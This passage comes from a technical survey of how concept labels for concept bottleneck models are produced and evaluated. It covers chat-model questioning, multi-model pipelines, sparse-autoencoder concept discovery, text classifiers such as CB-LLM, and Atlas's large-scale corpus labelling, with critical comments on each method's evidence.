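OWLv2 marked nearly every phrase as present, whether or not it was true, and did little better than chance at ranking true phrases above false ones. It presumably found the objects named in both phrases, such as a dog and a frisbee, and ignored the verb. For activities, it ranked the true phrase first in only 48.0% of pairs, compared with 86.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did worst on functional interactions, such as using a tool, where it was right in 70.5% of pairs.

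The comparison favours GPT-4o, because it wrote the phrases that it later judged. It didn't see the captions during the test, but it may find its own wording easier to interpret, and the phrases it wrote as false may match its own idea of what is false. People would have to check the pairs to rule this out. OWLv2's false positive rate is more informative, because a labeller that accepts 97% of false phrases is of little use for labelling relations, whoever wrote the phrases. The result is weaker evidence about parts and colours, which most bird concepts describe.

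### One question per concept

A chat model can label a concept by answering a multiple-choice question about it. For "black wings", the prompt might be:

> Black wings are wings whose feathers are mostly black. In this photograph, black wings are: A) visible, B) not visible. Reply with one letter.

The reply "A" becomes the label 1 and "B" becomes 0. Debole and colleagues train a CBM on labels from LLaVA, an open multimodal chat model. In *CBVLM*, Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2025) skip the training and put questions like this one to a chat model for each new image. They used ChatGPT to write their descriptions of the medical concepts.

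Models don't always reply with an option letter, so Patrício and colleagues first search the text for one. If they find none, a second language model tries to match the reply to an option, and if that also fails, they record the label as unknown. They don't use the probability that the model assigns to each letter, because earlier work found that it can disagree with the written answer. The labels therefore carry no measure of confidence. Some models, especially SkinGPT-4, which was built for dermatology, often described the image without answering the question.

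Each question covers one concept in one image, so $N$ images and $K$ concepts need $N \times K$ questions. CUB's 5,994 training photographs and 112 concepts need about 670,000. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and Shi and colleagues' vocabulary need 6.1 billion, which would take almost two years at 100 answers per second. Asking only about the concepts on the true class's list would require far fewer questions, but the labels would again depend on the class. A single prompt could instead list many concepts, but each answer could then depend on the ones before it. Patrício and colleagues say that having to ask about each concept separately is their method's main drawback, and suggest asking only about the most informative concepts.

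They tested twelve open models on four medical datasets. Their prompts can include up to four example images with the correct answers, chosen for their similarity to the new image. For several models, using four examples instead of none raised concept detection scores by more than 15%. The better results therefore depend on some human concept labels, although a tenth of the training images supplied enough useful examples.

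The table compares the best chat model for each dataset with a standard CBM trained on that dataset's concept labels. Balanced accuracy averages the share of present concepts marked present and the share of absent concepts marked absent, so random guessing gives 50%. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

| Dataset | Trained CBM, balanced accuracy | Chat model, balanced accuracy | Trained CBM, F1 | Chat model, F1 |
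|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt (magnified skin images) | 75.7% | 70.2% | 67.1% | 59.6% |
| SkinCon (skin photographs) | 72.8% | 79.8% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
| CORDA (chest x-rays) | 76.2% | 81.4% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| DDR (photographs of the retina) | 59.1% | 82.7% | 39.1% | 75.7% |

The chat models score higher than the CBMs on three of the four datasets, but the comparison favors them. For each dataset, the best of twelve chat models is compared with a single CBM. The CBMs also seem to have trained poorly, since their diagnoses on SkinCon and DDR were hardly better than guessing. The concept labels for CORDA came from another x-ray model, so the scores there measure agreement between two models. On Derm7pt, where the CBM worked reasonably well, it scored higher than every chat model.

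Rare concepts were the hardest to detect. No model detected a group of lung-lining abnormalities that appears in only four of CORDA's 1,601 x-rays. These were open models with around 8 billion parameters. Current models would probably do better, though a rare medical sign may be just as rare in their training data.

In CBVLM's final step, the chat model receives both the predicted concepts and the image, then makes the diagnosis. This step is not a true bottleneck, because the diagnosis could depend on something in the image that none of the concepts describe. Providing the concepts did improve the diagnoses, which suggests that the model used them, but this doesn't rule out that it also used other information from the image.

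### Diagnosis from a written list of concepts

An earlier method for skin lesions makes the diagnosis with a language model that is not given the image. In *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2024) first compute the similarity between an image and each concept with a CLIP-like model and apply a threshold. This step uses scores instead of questions, so it has all the weaknesses of scores. The resulting concepts, for example that the border is sharp and the colour uniform, then go into a prompt, and a language model replaces the final classifier and chooses between melanoma and a harmless mole. A doctor can correct a concept by editing the text.

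The results depend heavily on the image-text model. ExpLICD is a dermatology model already fine-tuned on a fixed set of skin concepts. "Mistral" is a general language model with 7 billion parameters. The figures are balanced accuracies for the diagnosis.

| Method | PH2 | Derm7pt | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM trained on human concept labels | 70.1% | 77.6% | 70.8% |
| CLIP and Mistral | 52.6% | 54.2% | 55.0% |
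| MONET and Mistral | 67.2% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| ExpLICD and Mistral | 77.4% | 79.1% | 75.5% |
| ExpLICD and a language model with examples | 85.1% | 79.8% | 75.0% |

Patrício and colleagues conclude that their method, without any training, outperforms CBMs. It does so only with ExpLICD, which itself needed concept-specific training. Even with ExpLICD, the small advantage on Derm7pt is doubtful, because the paper lists a sensitivity of 69.3% and a specificity of 89.5% for the CBM, which average to 79.4% rather than the reported 77.6%. On PH2, each test set has only 40 images.

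Replacing MONET's concepts with the human labels, to imitate a doctor's corrections, raised balanced accuracy on HAM10000 from 61.0% to 80.0% with a medical language model, but only from 53.5% to 58.0% with Mistral. Correct concepts are therefore not enough if the language model can't infer the diagnosis from them. Part of the improvement may come from the change of vocabulary, since MONET's concept list differs from the lists people used to label the datasets.

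A language model has no list of concept weights to read, unlike the final classifier of an ordinary CBM. The user knows which concepts the model received but can only find out how much each one mattered by changing the text and rerunning the model.

### Combining several models

Labellers make different mistakes, so comparing their labels can catch errors. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *VIGOR*, built a labelling pipeline that does this. Although VIGOR is a benchmark for multimodal models, its 1,000 images have the sort of labels a CBM needs, and masks marking the pixels that show each concept.

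The pipeline has four stages:

1. Collect 21,352 candidate concepts from existing datasets and captions, and have several language models remove entries that are malformed, not visible, compound, too broad or too specific. A concept stays if at least two models vote to keep it, and a final clean-up removes duplicates, which leaves 3,011.
2. Merge the labels that people have already given the images in datasets such as COCO, and have a multimodal model add visible concepts that are missing.
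3. Reuse existing masks where possible. For other concepts, generate candidate masks with five kinds of tool, including detectors and CLIP-based methods.
4. Show the candidates to three multimodal models, each of which picks the best one or rejects them all. A mask stays if at least two models choose it.

The first stage removes "happy" because it isn't visible and "red striped shirt" because it combines several concepts. The finished benchmark has about 31,400 masks, 18,000 from existing datasets and 13,400 from the pipeline. Attention maps from multimodal models worked better for colours and edges, while segmentation tools worked better for objects and materials.

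Three people rated 500 randomly chosen decisions by the verifying models. They agreed or strongly agreed in 82.6% of ratings, were neutral in 4.7% and disagreed in 12.7%. Agreement was highest for objects and their parts (84.9%) and lower for colours and edges (79.0%) and for textures, materials and shapes (78.6%), which are very important for telling birds apart. Of the disagreements, 55.8% were good masks that the models had rejected and 44.2% were bad masks that they had accepted. Requiring two votes made the pipeline only slightly more likely to miss a concept than to accept a wrong one.

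These ratings cover decisions about masks, so they don't give the share of correct concept labels. VIGOR also records only what is present. A concept missing from an image's list may be absent from the image, or the multimodal model may have overlooked it. Anyone training a CBM on such data would again have to decide whether to treat missing concepts as zero or unknown.

Chen and colleagues used the masks to test whether 26 open multimodal models relate a concept to the right part of the image. They compared each mask with evidence taken from inside the model. The best model located the right area for only 38.7% of concepts by their pointing measure. This low score is a reason not to assume that a chat model that correctly answers "black wings" based its answer on the wings. It doesn't mean that the model's answers are wrong, because a model may use information that this kind of evidence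 doesn't capture.

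## Discovering concepts inside a model and naming them afterwards

The methods described so far start with a named concept and then look for it in images. This can fail if the backbone's features don't represent the concept. Some newer methods instead search the backbone's features for recurring patterns, treat each pattern as a concept, and then name it. The search requires no concept labels and no list of concepts written by a language model.

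### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a network's feature vector are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Discover-then-Name* (2024), train one on CLIP's image vectors. For an image vector $a$, it computes

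$$z = \max(0,\, W_E^\top a), \qquad \hat a = W_D^\top z.$$

Each number in $z$ is the activation of one unit, and that unit's row in $W_D$ is its dictionary vector. With the smallest CLIP model they used, $a$ has 1,024 numbers and $z$ has 8,192. Training minimises

$$L(a) = \|\hat a - a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term makes the reconstruction $\hat a$ resemble the original vector. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Neither term involves labels, so any large set of images will do. Rao and colleagues used CC3M, a collection of about three million images from the web.

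For example, suppose an image of a bird on grass has the vector (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary contains "grass" at (1, 0), "bird" at (0, 1) and a third vector at (0.6, 0.8). The first two reconstruct the image exactly with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, a total of 2.8. The third reconstructs it alone with an activation of 2. The penalty favours the smaller total, and so the third unit, which stands for a bird on grass. Sparsity encourages simple descriptions, but the units it produces don't always match the concepts a person would choose. Rao and colleagues also note that sparsity doesn't guarantee units that people can interpret.

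### Naming units with the nearest word

The dictionary vectors lie in CLIP's space, so CLIP's text encoder $T$ can provide names for them. Unit $c$, with dictionary vector $p_c$, gets the word

$$s_c = \arg\max_{v \in V} \cos(p_c, T(v)),$$

where $V$ contains the 20,000 most common English words. In the example above, the third vector has a cosine of 0.8 with "bird" and 0.6 with "grass", so its name would be "bird".

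The final step is to train a sparse linear classifier on the activations $z$. The units and their names stay the same for every task, so a new dataset needs only a new classifier. The table shows accuracy with the smallest CLIP model. The last column gives the best accuracy among up to four earlier methods, including LaBo and label-free CBM, using the same backbone.

| Dataset | Linear classifier on CLIP's features | Discover-then-Name | Best earlier method |
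|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.3% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| Places365 | 53.4% | 53.5% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 69.1% |

With a larger CLIP model, Discover-then-Name was the most accurate CBM on all four datasets. Its accuracy was close to that of the plain linear classifier, which is not surprising because the autoencoder learned to preserve the information in CLIP's features. The predictions don't use the names, so these results don't show whether the names are correct.

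The names can still help a user edit the model. Rao and colleagues trained a version on Waterbirds, a dataset with misleading backgrounds, and kept only five concepts per class. The land bird concepts were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", and the water bird concepts were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". Removing the five that don't name birds raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for water birds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%. However, the remaining concepts are themselves kinds of bird, and an explanation that a water bird resembles a gull is less informative than one that mentions its webbed feet.

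### Extracting concepts from any classifier

Discover-then-Name depends on CLIP for its names. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), Schrodi, Schur and colleagues start from an ordinary image classifier and represent each concept by example images instead of a word. They developed the method further in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2025, presented at ICML 2026).

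They collect the classifier's features for many images in a matrix $A$, with one row per image, and look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; C \ge 0} \|A - UC\|_F^2.$$

Each row of $C$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one image. Since no entry can be negative, concepts can add up but never cancel out. This tends to produce recognisable parts and textures, such as a saw blade or tiger fur. The value of a concept for a new image is the cosine similarity between the image's features and the concept vector, rescaled so that values are comparable across concepts.

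These similarities are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every concept affects the score of some class. The researchers found the same problem in label-free CBM, where an average of 4,238 out of 4,521 concepts influenced the class scores for an ImageNet photograph. They therefore put a gate between the concept values and the final classifier. If $s$ is the list of concept values, the 2024 version computes

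$$\pi(x) = \max(0,\, s - o),$$

where $o$ holds a learned threshold for each concept, and a penalty on $\pi(x)$ encourages zeros. The later paper compares this gate with two others and prefers one that keeps only the $k$ largest values after subtracting the thresholds. For example, with values of 2.4, 1.1, 0.6 and −0.3 and thresholds of 0.5, the first gate gives 1.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. With $k = 2$, the new gate also sets the third value to zero.

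Using $k = 42$ of its 3,000 concepts per ImageNet image, the model reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the original classifier and 78.8% for VLG-CBM, which learns from detector labels. On CUB and Places365, VLG-CBM was about half a percentage point more accurate than the model.

Without a gate, about 9 concepts accounted for 95% of the contributions to the predicted class's score, and the gate reduced this to 5. The reduction from 3,000 concepts to 42 therefore matters mainly to someone who wants to understand the scores of all 1,000 classes. Using fewer concepts also limits leakage. When Schrodi and colleagues replaced the discovered concept vectors with random ones, accuracy fell quickly as $k$ decreased, while the model remained accurate with the discovered concepts.

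### Adding concepts until the model matches a teacher

A general dictionary has thousands of concepts, most of them irrelevant to any one task. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, select a small set by comparing the CBM with a teacher, an ordinary network trained for the same task on the same backbone. Their concept pool comes from a sparse autoencoder that processes small patches of each image, so it also shows where a concept is active. The method, AnyBottle, usually starts with the single concept that best explains the teacher's outputs. In each round, it then

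1. fits the teacher's outputs as well as possible with the concepts chosen so far, and records the remaining errors in a matrix $R$;
2. takes the images with the largest errors and finds the patches that matter to the teacher but not to the current CBM;
3. makes a shortlist of concepts that are active in those patches;
4. adds the concept that best matches the errors and retrains the CBM.

If $c_j$ lists the values of concept $j$ for all images, its score in the last step is

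$$s_j = \frac{\|c_j^\top R\|_2}{\|c_j\|_2}.$$

Suppose there are three images and a single output, with errors of 2, 0 and −1. A concept active only in the first image, with values (1, 0, 0), scores 2. A concept equally active in all three images scores $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, because using it to correct the first error makes the third worse. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, round 11 added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and round 15 added small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

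The rounds end when the CBM is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving. AnyBottle then trains the final classifier with nested dropout. At each training step, it picks a random length $l$, keeps the first $l$ concepts in the order the rounds added them, and sets the rest to zero, so the classifier learns to make a prediction from the first 5 concepts, the first 20 or all of them. For a new image, it can add concepts one at a time and stop once its confidence is high enough. The classifier needed two active concepts to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

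The table shows the number of concepts selected and the difference in accuracy from the teacher, with every class counting equally.

| Dataset | Concepts | Difference from teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 varied ImageNet classes) | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 |
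| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | −2.2 |
| AG News (topics of news articles) | 94 | −0.2 |
| PubMed-20k (roles of sentences in medical abstracts) | 100 | 0.0 |

On AG News, AnyBottle with 94 concepts was at least as accurate as a linear classifier that used the whole pool, with over 31,000 active concepts. AnyBottle also needed fewer concepts than four earlier methods on all but one of the image datasets, although each method used its own backbone and teacher.

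A poor teacher limits the results. In a second PubMed-20k test, the teacher was a small language model, prompted without training, that did little better than chance. AnyBottle reached 43.8%, compared with 70.9% for a linear classifier on the whole pool. A bottleneck can also copy its teacher's shortcuts. If the teacher recognises harmless lesions by the stickers beside them, a sticker concept will reduce the errors in $R$ as well as any medical sign would.

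### Testing the names

Most of the evidence on names comes from the images where a concept is most active. In the user study of *Discover-then-Name*, 22 people saw a name and the twelve most activating images for each of 15 autoencoder units and 9 original CLIP features. They rated whether the images shared a concept and whether the name fitted it. The autoencoder's units scored higher on both questions, but those whose dictionary vectors were furthest from any word often showed no clear concept. The study sampled equally from units with close, intermediate and distant names, so this problem affects a substantial part of the dictionary.

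Even a unit that responds consistently to one concept can get a poor name if the vocabulary lacks the right word. Two units were named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary gave each unit the right name. When the researchers instead removed "bridge", the names became "Prague" and "Lisbon", probably because Prague has a well-known arch bridge and Lisbon has a well-known suspension bridge.

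Schrodi and colleagues looked at the nine image crops that best matched each of 100 randomly chosen concepts and found that 12 of them mixed several meanings. They also asked GPT-4o to name concepts from such crops. Most of the names fitted, but GPT-4o called one concept "motorcycle racing" although the crops included a baseball player and a cyclist. The researchers suspect the concept is safety equipment. They corrected GPT-4o's names by hand where necessary, which is practical for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

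In a separate user study, ten people with a machine learning background compared explanations for 200 predictions. They preferred this model's explanations in about 65–70% of cases and label-free CBM's in about 15%. But they judged which explanation was easier to understand, so the study doesn't measure how often a name is right.

A stronger test changes the image and checks whether the concept's value changes too. When Schrodi and colleagues erased the blade from a photograph of a chainsaw, the similarity to the saw-blade concept fell from about 0.5 to 0.25. They show only a few such examples. AnyBottle automates the test with a multimodal agent that looks at a concept's top images, generates or edits others and checks how the activation responds. It can run up to 25 rounds of experiments per concept, which would be too expensive for a full dictionary. The agent still makes mistakes, such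 as naming one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet" when several of the top images seem to show a chainsaw handle. Stammer and colleagues did not have people check the names systematically, and they recommend human review before anyone uses such a model for important decisions.

Top images also reveal little about weaker activations, which the classifier also uses. A unit called "bridge" might respond strongly to bridges and weakly to any river, and a person who sees only the top twelve images would not notice the weaker response. The text experiments in AnyBottle partly address this. A language model describes a concept from the documents where the concept is most active, then uses only that description to predict its activation in 20 other documents, half of them with weak or no activation. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.47 on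 AG News and 0.53 on PubMed-20k, so the descriptions capture part of what the concepts respond to but miss a good deal.

Only one of these tests used human concept labels. Rao and colleagues named their units with the 102 attributes of SUNAttributes, a dataset of labelled scenes, and compared the results with the human labels for each image. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of concepts marked by both people and the model divided by the number marked by at least one of them. The average was 18.3% for the discovered concepts and 22.0% for CLIP's direct similarity to the attribute names. On this test, finding concepts first and naming them later gave slightly worse labels than starting with the names. The autoencoder had not been trained to find these particular attributes, but a user who needs specific concepts would face the same difficulty.

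### Discovered or chosen concepts

The main advantage of discovered concepts is that the backbone can already detect them. Schrodi and colleagues took eleven example explanations and counted how many of the five most important concepts in each were visible in the image. For their own model, 49 of 55 were visible, compared with 14 for label-free CBM and 16 for VLG-CBM. The sample is small and they chose it themselves, but the difference is large. Concepts taken from the features are less likely to be ones the image doesn't show, such as "wealthy person", which label-free CBM used to explain a limousine.

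Sparse activations also make interventions clearer, because an autoencoder's unit is usually exactly zero, whereas a CLIP score has no natural value for "absent". However, if two units both respond to bridges, one can still influence the answer after the other is set to zero.

A concept found in the network can still be wrong. One of Rao and colleagues' units, named "plane", was active for an airport terminal, and they expect such associations to carry over from CLIP. The search also finds only concepts that are prominent in its training images. For example, CC3M's general photographs produced no concepts for fine-grained bird parts like those in CUB. On skin lesions, AnyBottle using a dictionary learned from general web images was 12.4 points less accurate than its teacher. Adjusting the dictionary to the task reduced the gap to 2.2 points, but it also adapted the concepts to the teacher's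 decisions.

A dermatologist who needs "irregular streaks" in the explanation can't specify that concept in any of these methods. They would have to search the discovered concepts for a match, which may not exist, and test it on labelled images.

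## Labelling documents, and using reports to label images

A document classifier can also have a concept bottleneck. It might use concepts such as "overpriced" and "generous portions" to predict whether a restaurant review is positive. Labelling documents is simpler in one respect, because the concept name and the document are both text. A single text encoder can compare them, and a language model can read the document and answer questions about it. The same tools can label images that come with written descriptions, such as x-rays and tissue slides with doctors' reports.

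### Scoring texts by similarity

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) adapted label-free CBM to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. Their method, CB-LLM, starts by prompting ChatGPT for features that often appear in documents of each class, with one prompt per class and four hand-written examples. They used four datasets: SST2 (sentences from film reviews), Yelp (reviews of businesses), AG News (news articles on four topics) and DBpedia (encyclopedia entries in 14 classes). The list for each dataset had 208 to 476 concepts.

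A sentence encoder $E$ then turns every concept and every document into a vector, and the score of concept $c_i$ for document $x$ is

$$S_i(x) = E(c_i) \cdot E(x).$$

This is fast because the encoder processes each text only once. Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) point out in *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* that $m$ documents and $k$ concepts need $m + k$ runs of the encoder, while a model that judges each pair needs $mk$ runs. For DBpedia's 560,000 training documents, that is about 560,000 runs instead of 267 million. Scoring the documents took 1.7 hours. A language model with 8 billion parameters needed 8.8 hours to label 1,000 documents, so the full dataset would have taken about 200 days.

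These scores share the weakness of CLIP's. "The food was not overpriced" is close to "overpriced" because both are about price.

### A correction that uses the answer

To fix wrong scores, CB-LLM applies what Sun and colleagues call automatic concept correction. Let $M(c_i)$ be the class for which ChatGPT wrote concept $c_i$, and let $y$ be the document's true class. The corrected label is

$$S_i^{\text{ACC}}(x) = \begin{cases} S_i(x) & \text{if } S_i(x) > 0 \text{ and } M(c_i) = y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

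The table gives made-up scores for four concepts in the review "The lobster was delicious, but the bill was outrageous". The last two columns show the labels the review gets if its author rated the restaurant negatively or positively.

| Concept | Written for | Score | Label if negative | Label if positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overpriced | negative reviews | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| amazing flavours | positive reviews | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
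| rude staff | negative reviews | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| clean and inviting ambiance | positive reviews | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

Every label differs between the two cases, even though the text is the same. If the reviewer gave a negative rating, the correction deletes "amazing flavours", which the review clearly supports, and keeps a small value for "rude staff", which the review doesn't mention. Any label above zero also reveals the class.

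Training an extractor on these labels encourages it to learn the class first. Suppose that, for a negative review, it ignores what the text says about food and prices and outputs 1 for both negative concepts and 0 for both positive ones. These outputs have a correlation of 0.12 with the original scores but 0.79 with the corrected labels. VLG-CBM's restricted queries for images create a similar problem, but a concept gets a positive label only if the detector finds it.

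The table shows CB-LLM's accuracy when its backbone is RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The third row uses labels that a language model gave to 1,000 documents per dataset.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM, original scores | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM, corrected scores | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| CBM with language-model labels | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
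| RoBERTa without concepts | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

The correction raised accuracy by about 3.6 points on average, to roughly the level of an ordinary classifier. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that it repairs inaccurate scores. A simpler explanation is that the corrected scores make the class part of the training target for the extractor and the backbone, much as in ordinary fine-tuning. With the original scores, only the final linear classifier learns from the class labels.

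They also write that CB-LLM clearly outperforms language-model labelling even without the correction. This is true with GPT-2 as the backbone, but with RoBERTa the language-model labels gave higher accuracy on three of the four datasets, even though they covered only 1,000 documents per dataset.

### What people thought of CB-LLM's concepts

Crowd workers saw a concept's name with the five texts that had the highest values for it, and rated the match from 1 to 5. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the comparison 2.75. The study covered only the five concepts with the highest activations in each dataset, and three workers rated each. It is also unclear what the comparison was, because Sun and colleagues describe it in the main text as the CBM trained on language-model labels, but in the appendix as texts picked at random. If the appendix is right, the result shows only that the concepts beat chance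 on average, and they didn't beat it on SST2, where both scored 3.47.

One of the texts that most strongly activated "clever and unexpected humor" is a complaint about a film in which elbows in the face are meant to be funny. The text is about humour, which is enough for a high similarity score, but it describes the opposite of the concept.

In a second task, workers compared explanations for 20 texts and preferred CB-LLM's in half of their answers and the alternative in under 30%. Some of the published explanations have little to do with the text. For a favourable review of a circus show, the most important concept was "engaging podcasts", and the top five also included "quick and easy setup" and "thorough examinations". A complaint about the price of a haircut was classified as negative partly because of "no valet service". These concepts match the review's class but not its content, which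 is expected when the extractor is rewarded for recognising the class.

The concepts do capture some of what they name, however. When Sun and colleagues disabled "overpriced" in the Yelp model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model labelled 79% of those reviews as describing something as overpriced. For "unappetizing food", the figure was 85% of 370 reviews. Sun and colleagues don't report what share of all negative reviews complain about prices or food, which would make these figures more informative.

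### Asking a language model what a text says

A language model can read a whole review and take account of words like "not". Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, had GPT-4 label reviews this way. Each prompt contains three examples that people have labelled, followed by the new review and a question such as:

> According to this review, how is the acting in the film? Answer positive, negative or unknown.

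"Unknown" covers reviews that don't discuss the acting. Without this option, the model would have to guess or treat the omission as criticism. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a reviewer asked for a refund, the options can be "present", "absent" and "unknown". BC-LLM, which revises its concept list during training, also has a language model answer questions about each document.

Tan and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with human labels for four concepts in restaurant reviews and four in film reviews. The last column shows the accuracy of always giving the most common human label.

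| Concept | GPT-4 matches the human label | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 77.9% | 40.8% |
| Service | 78.7% | 48.2% |
| Ambiance | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| Noise | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Acting | 73.0% | 38.0% |
| Storyline | 64.0% | 40.0% |
| Emotional arousal | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Cinematography | 66.5% | 59.0% |

GPT-4 was far better than the simple rule for food, service and acting, but slightly worse for noise. Most reviews don't mention noise, so GPT-4 must often have found an opinion about it where people found none. In one published example, it labelled a bakery's waiting area as positive, and a person changed the label to unknown. The reviewer had praised the shop as clean and spacious but hadn't mentioned a place to wait.

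These results come from a 2023 model, and newer models probably do better. Some disagreement may also come from the question itself, because whether a film's "emotional arousal" is positive is partly a matter of opinion.

Because the machine-made labels are noisy, Tan and colleagues don't train on them directly. They blend each training example with another one, chosen at random from the human-labelled and machine-labelled reviews together. If $c^{(i)}$ and $c^{(j)}$ are the concept labels of the two reviews, the blended label is

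$$\hat c = \lambda c^{(i)} + (1-\lambda)\, c^{(j)}, \qquad \lambda \ge 0.5,$$

and the reviews' feature vectors and answers are blended in the same proportion. This discourages the model from fitting any single label too closely. On restaurant reviews, with a BERT backbone, adding the machine-labelled reviews without blending lowered concept accuracy from 93.7% to 89.6%, and blending brought it to 94.4%. The first figure isn't fully comparable with the others, because the expanded test set appears to include reviews that only GPT-4 had labelled.

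### Ten labels and seven raters

People sometimes check machine-made labels by rating a small sample. In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that rely on a review's topic, for example by predicting that reviews about food are positive. To get the concept labels they needed, they had GPT-4o name the main concept of each review in one word and then group these words into a shorter list.

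Kocak and colleagues randomly selected ten labels from Yelp and ten from IMDB, a collection of film reviews. Seven people rated how accurately each label reflected its review, from 1 ("not accurately at all") to 5 ("extremely accurately"). The average rating was 4.31 for Yelp and 3.81 for IMDB. The agreement rate, which counts ratings above 3, was 100% for Yelp and 70% for IMDB. They conclude that the labels are largely plausible and reliable enough for later use.

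The sample is too small to show much about reliability. Seven raters can judge fairly well whether each label is right, but the sample still has only ten labels. If only 74% of all the Yelp labels were good, a random sample of ten would still be all good about 5% of the time. For IMDB, if 70% means that seven of the ten labels were acceptable, the 95% confidence interval for the whole dataset runs from about 35% to 93%. The check can rule out labels that are mostly nonsense, at least for Yelp, but it can't distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 20%.

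The raters also saw the label before judging it, and agreeing with a label is easier than coming up with it independently. Each review has only one label, so the check doesn't test the most important requirement for a CBM, a correct value for every concept in the vocabulary, including missing ones.

### Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens

Training a language model with concepts requires labels for far more text than a large model can affordably annotate. Monson, Azim and Adebayo (2025), in *Atlas*, describe how Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, labelled a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with over 33,000 concepts. The work had three stages:

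1. **Tagging.** They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, most of them 150 to 256 tokens long. An open language model with 24 billion parameters wrote 10 to 15 free-form tags for each passage, covering things like its topic, purpose and tone.
2. **Merging.** This produced 14 million different tags. A sentence encoder and a clustering algorithm sorted them into 80,000 groups, and the language model rated how well each group held together. About 17,400 groups failed. The language model named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts.
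3. **Training a labeller.** Each passage inherited the concepts that its tags had ended up in. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, learned to predict these concepts from the text and then labelled the whole corpus, about 11 billion passages.

Merging makes the labels less specific. In one published example, a passage about the moons of the outer planets has the tag "icy-satellites", which becomes "Planetary moons". In another, a passage about two gods competing for a goddess has the tag "goddess-suitors", which becomes "Divine Feminine Figures", a concept that fits the goddess but does not cover the suitors.

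The tags record only what the language model noticed. A passage about a football club's debts might have tags for football but none for finance. The labeller therefore treats a missing concept as unknown, as the masked loss for detector labels does. Because this leaves no reliable negative examples, Guide Labs adds a loss designed for data with positive and unlabelled examples. If a concept is truly present in a share $\pi$ of all passages, the standard form of this loss is

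$$\pi\, \ell_P^{+} + \max\big(0,\; \ell_U^{-} - \pi\, \ell_P^{-}\big).$$

Here $\ell_P^{+}$ is the average loss on the known positives. $\ell_U^{-}$ is the average loss on the unlabelled passages if we treat them all as lacking the concept, and $\ell_P^{-}$ is the average loss on the known positives if we treat them the same way. Suppose $\pi$ is 0.1, $\ell_U^{-}$ is 0.30 and $\ell_P^{-}$ is 2.0. Hidden positives should account for about 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.20 of the 0.30, so the remaining 0.10 counts as error on passages that lack the concept. The method can't identify those passages, and it needs a reasonable estimate of $\pi$.

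### How good Atlas's labels are

Monson and colleagues report that about 97% of the labeller's labels score at least 2 out of 5, their threshold for success, at which the concept is at least minimally present. They measured this on the 2.3 million passages used to train the labeller. A later account, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, adds a test on about 597,000 new passages. A language model gave the ratings.

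| What the language model rated | Average rating | Scored 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | 3.62 | 97.5% of tags |
| Concepts inherited from tags | 3.50 | 98.0% of concepts |
| Labeller's predictions for new passages | 2.94 | 95.5% of passage averages |

The labels in the last row are the ones that matter for training the final model, and they are the weakest. That row also uses a more lenient measure of success than the others, because a passage can average 2 or more even if some of its labels score 1. People rated tags and inherited concepts for 50 passages and scored them about 0.4 points higher than the language model did. Guide Labs reports no comparable human ratings for the new passages. All of these ratings cover only the concepts a passage was given, so they don't measure how many applicable concepts are missing.

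Guide Labs also tested whether the concept names make sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw words unusually common in the passages with that concept and tried to name what the words shared. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and judged 17% to be incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, other annotators then rated several possible names without knowing where each came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less.

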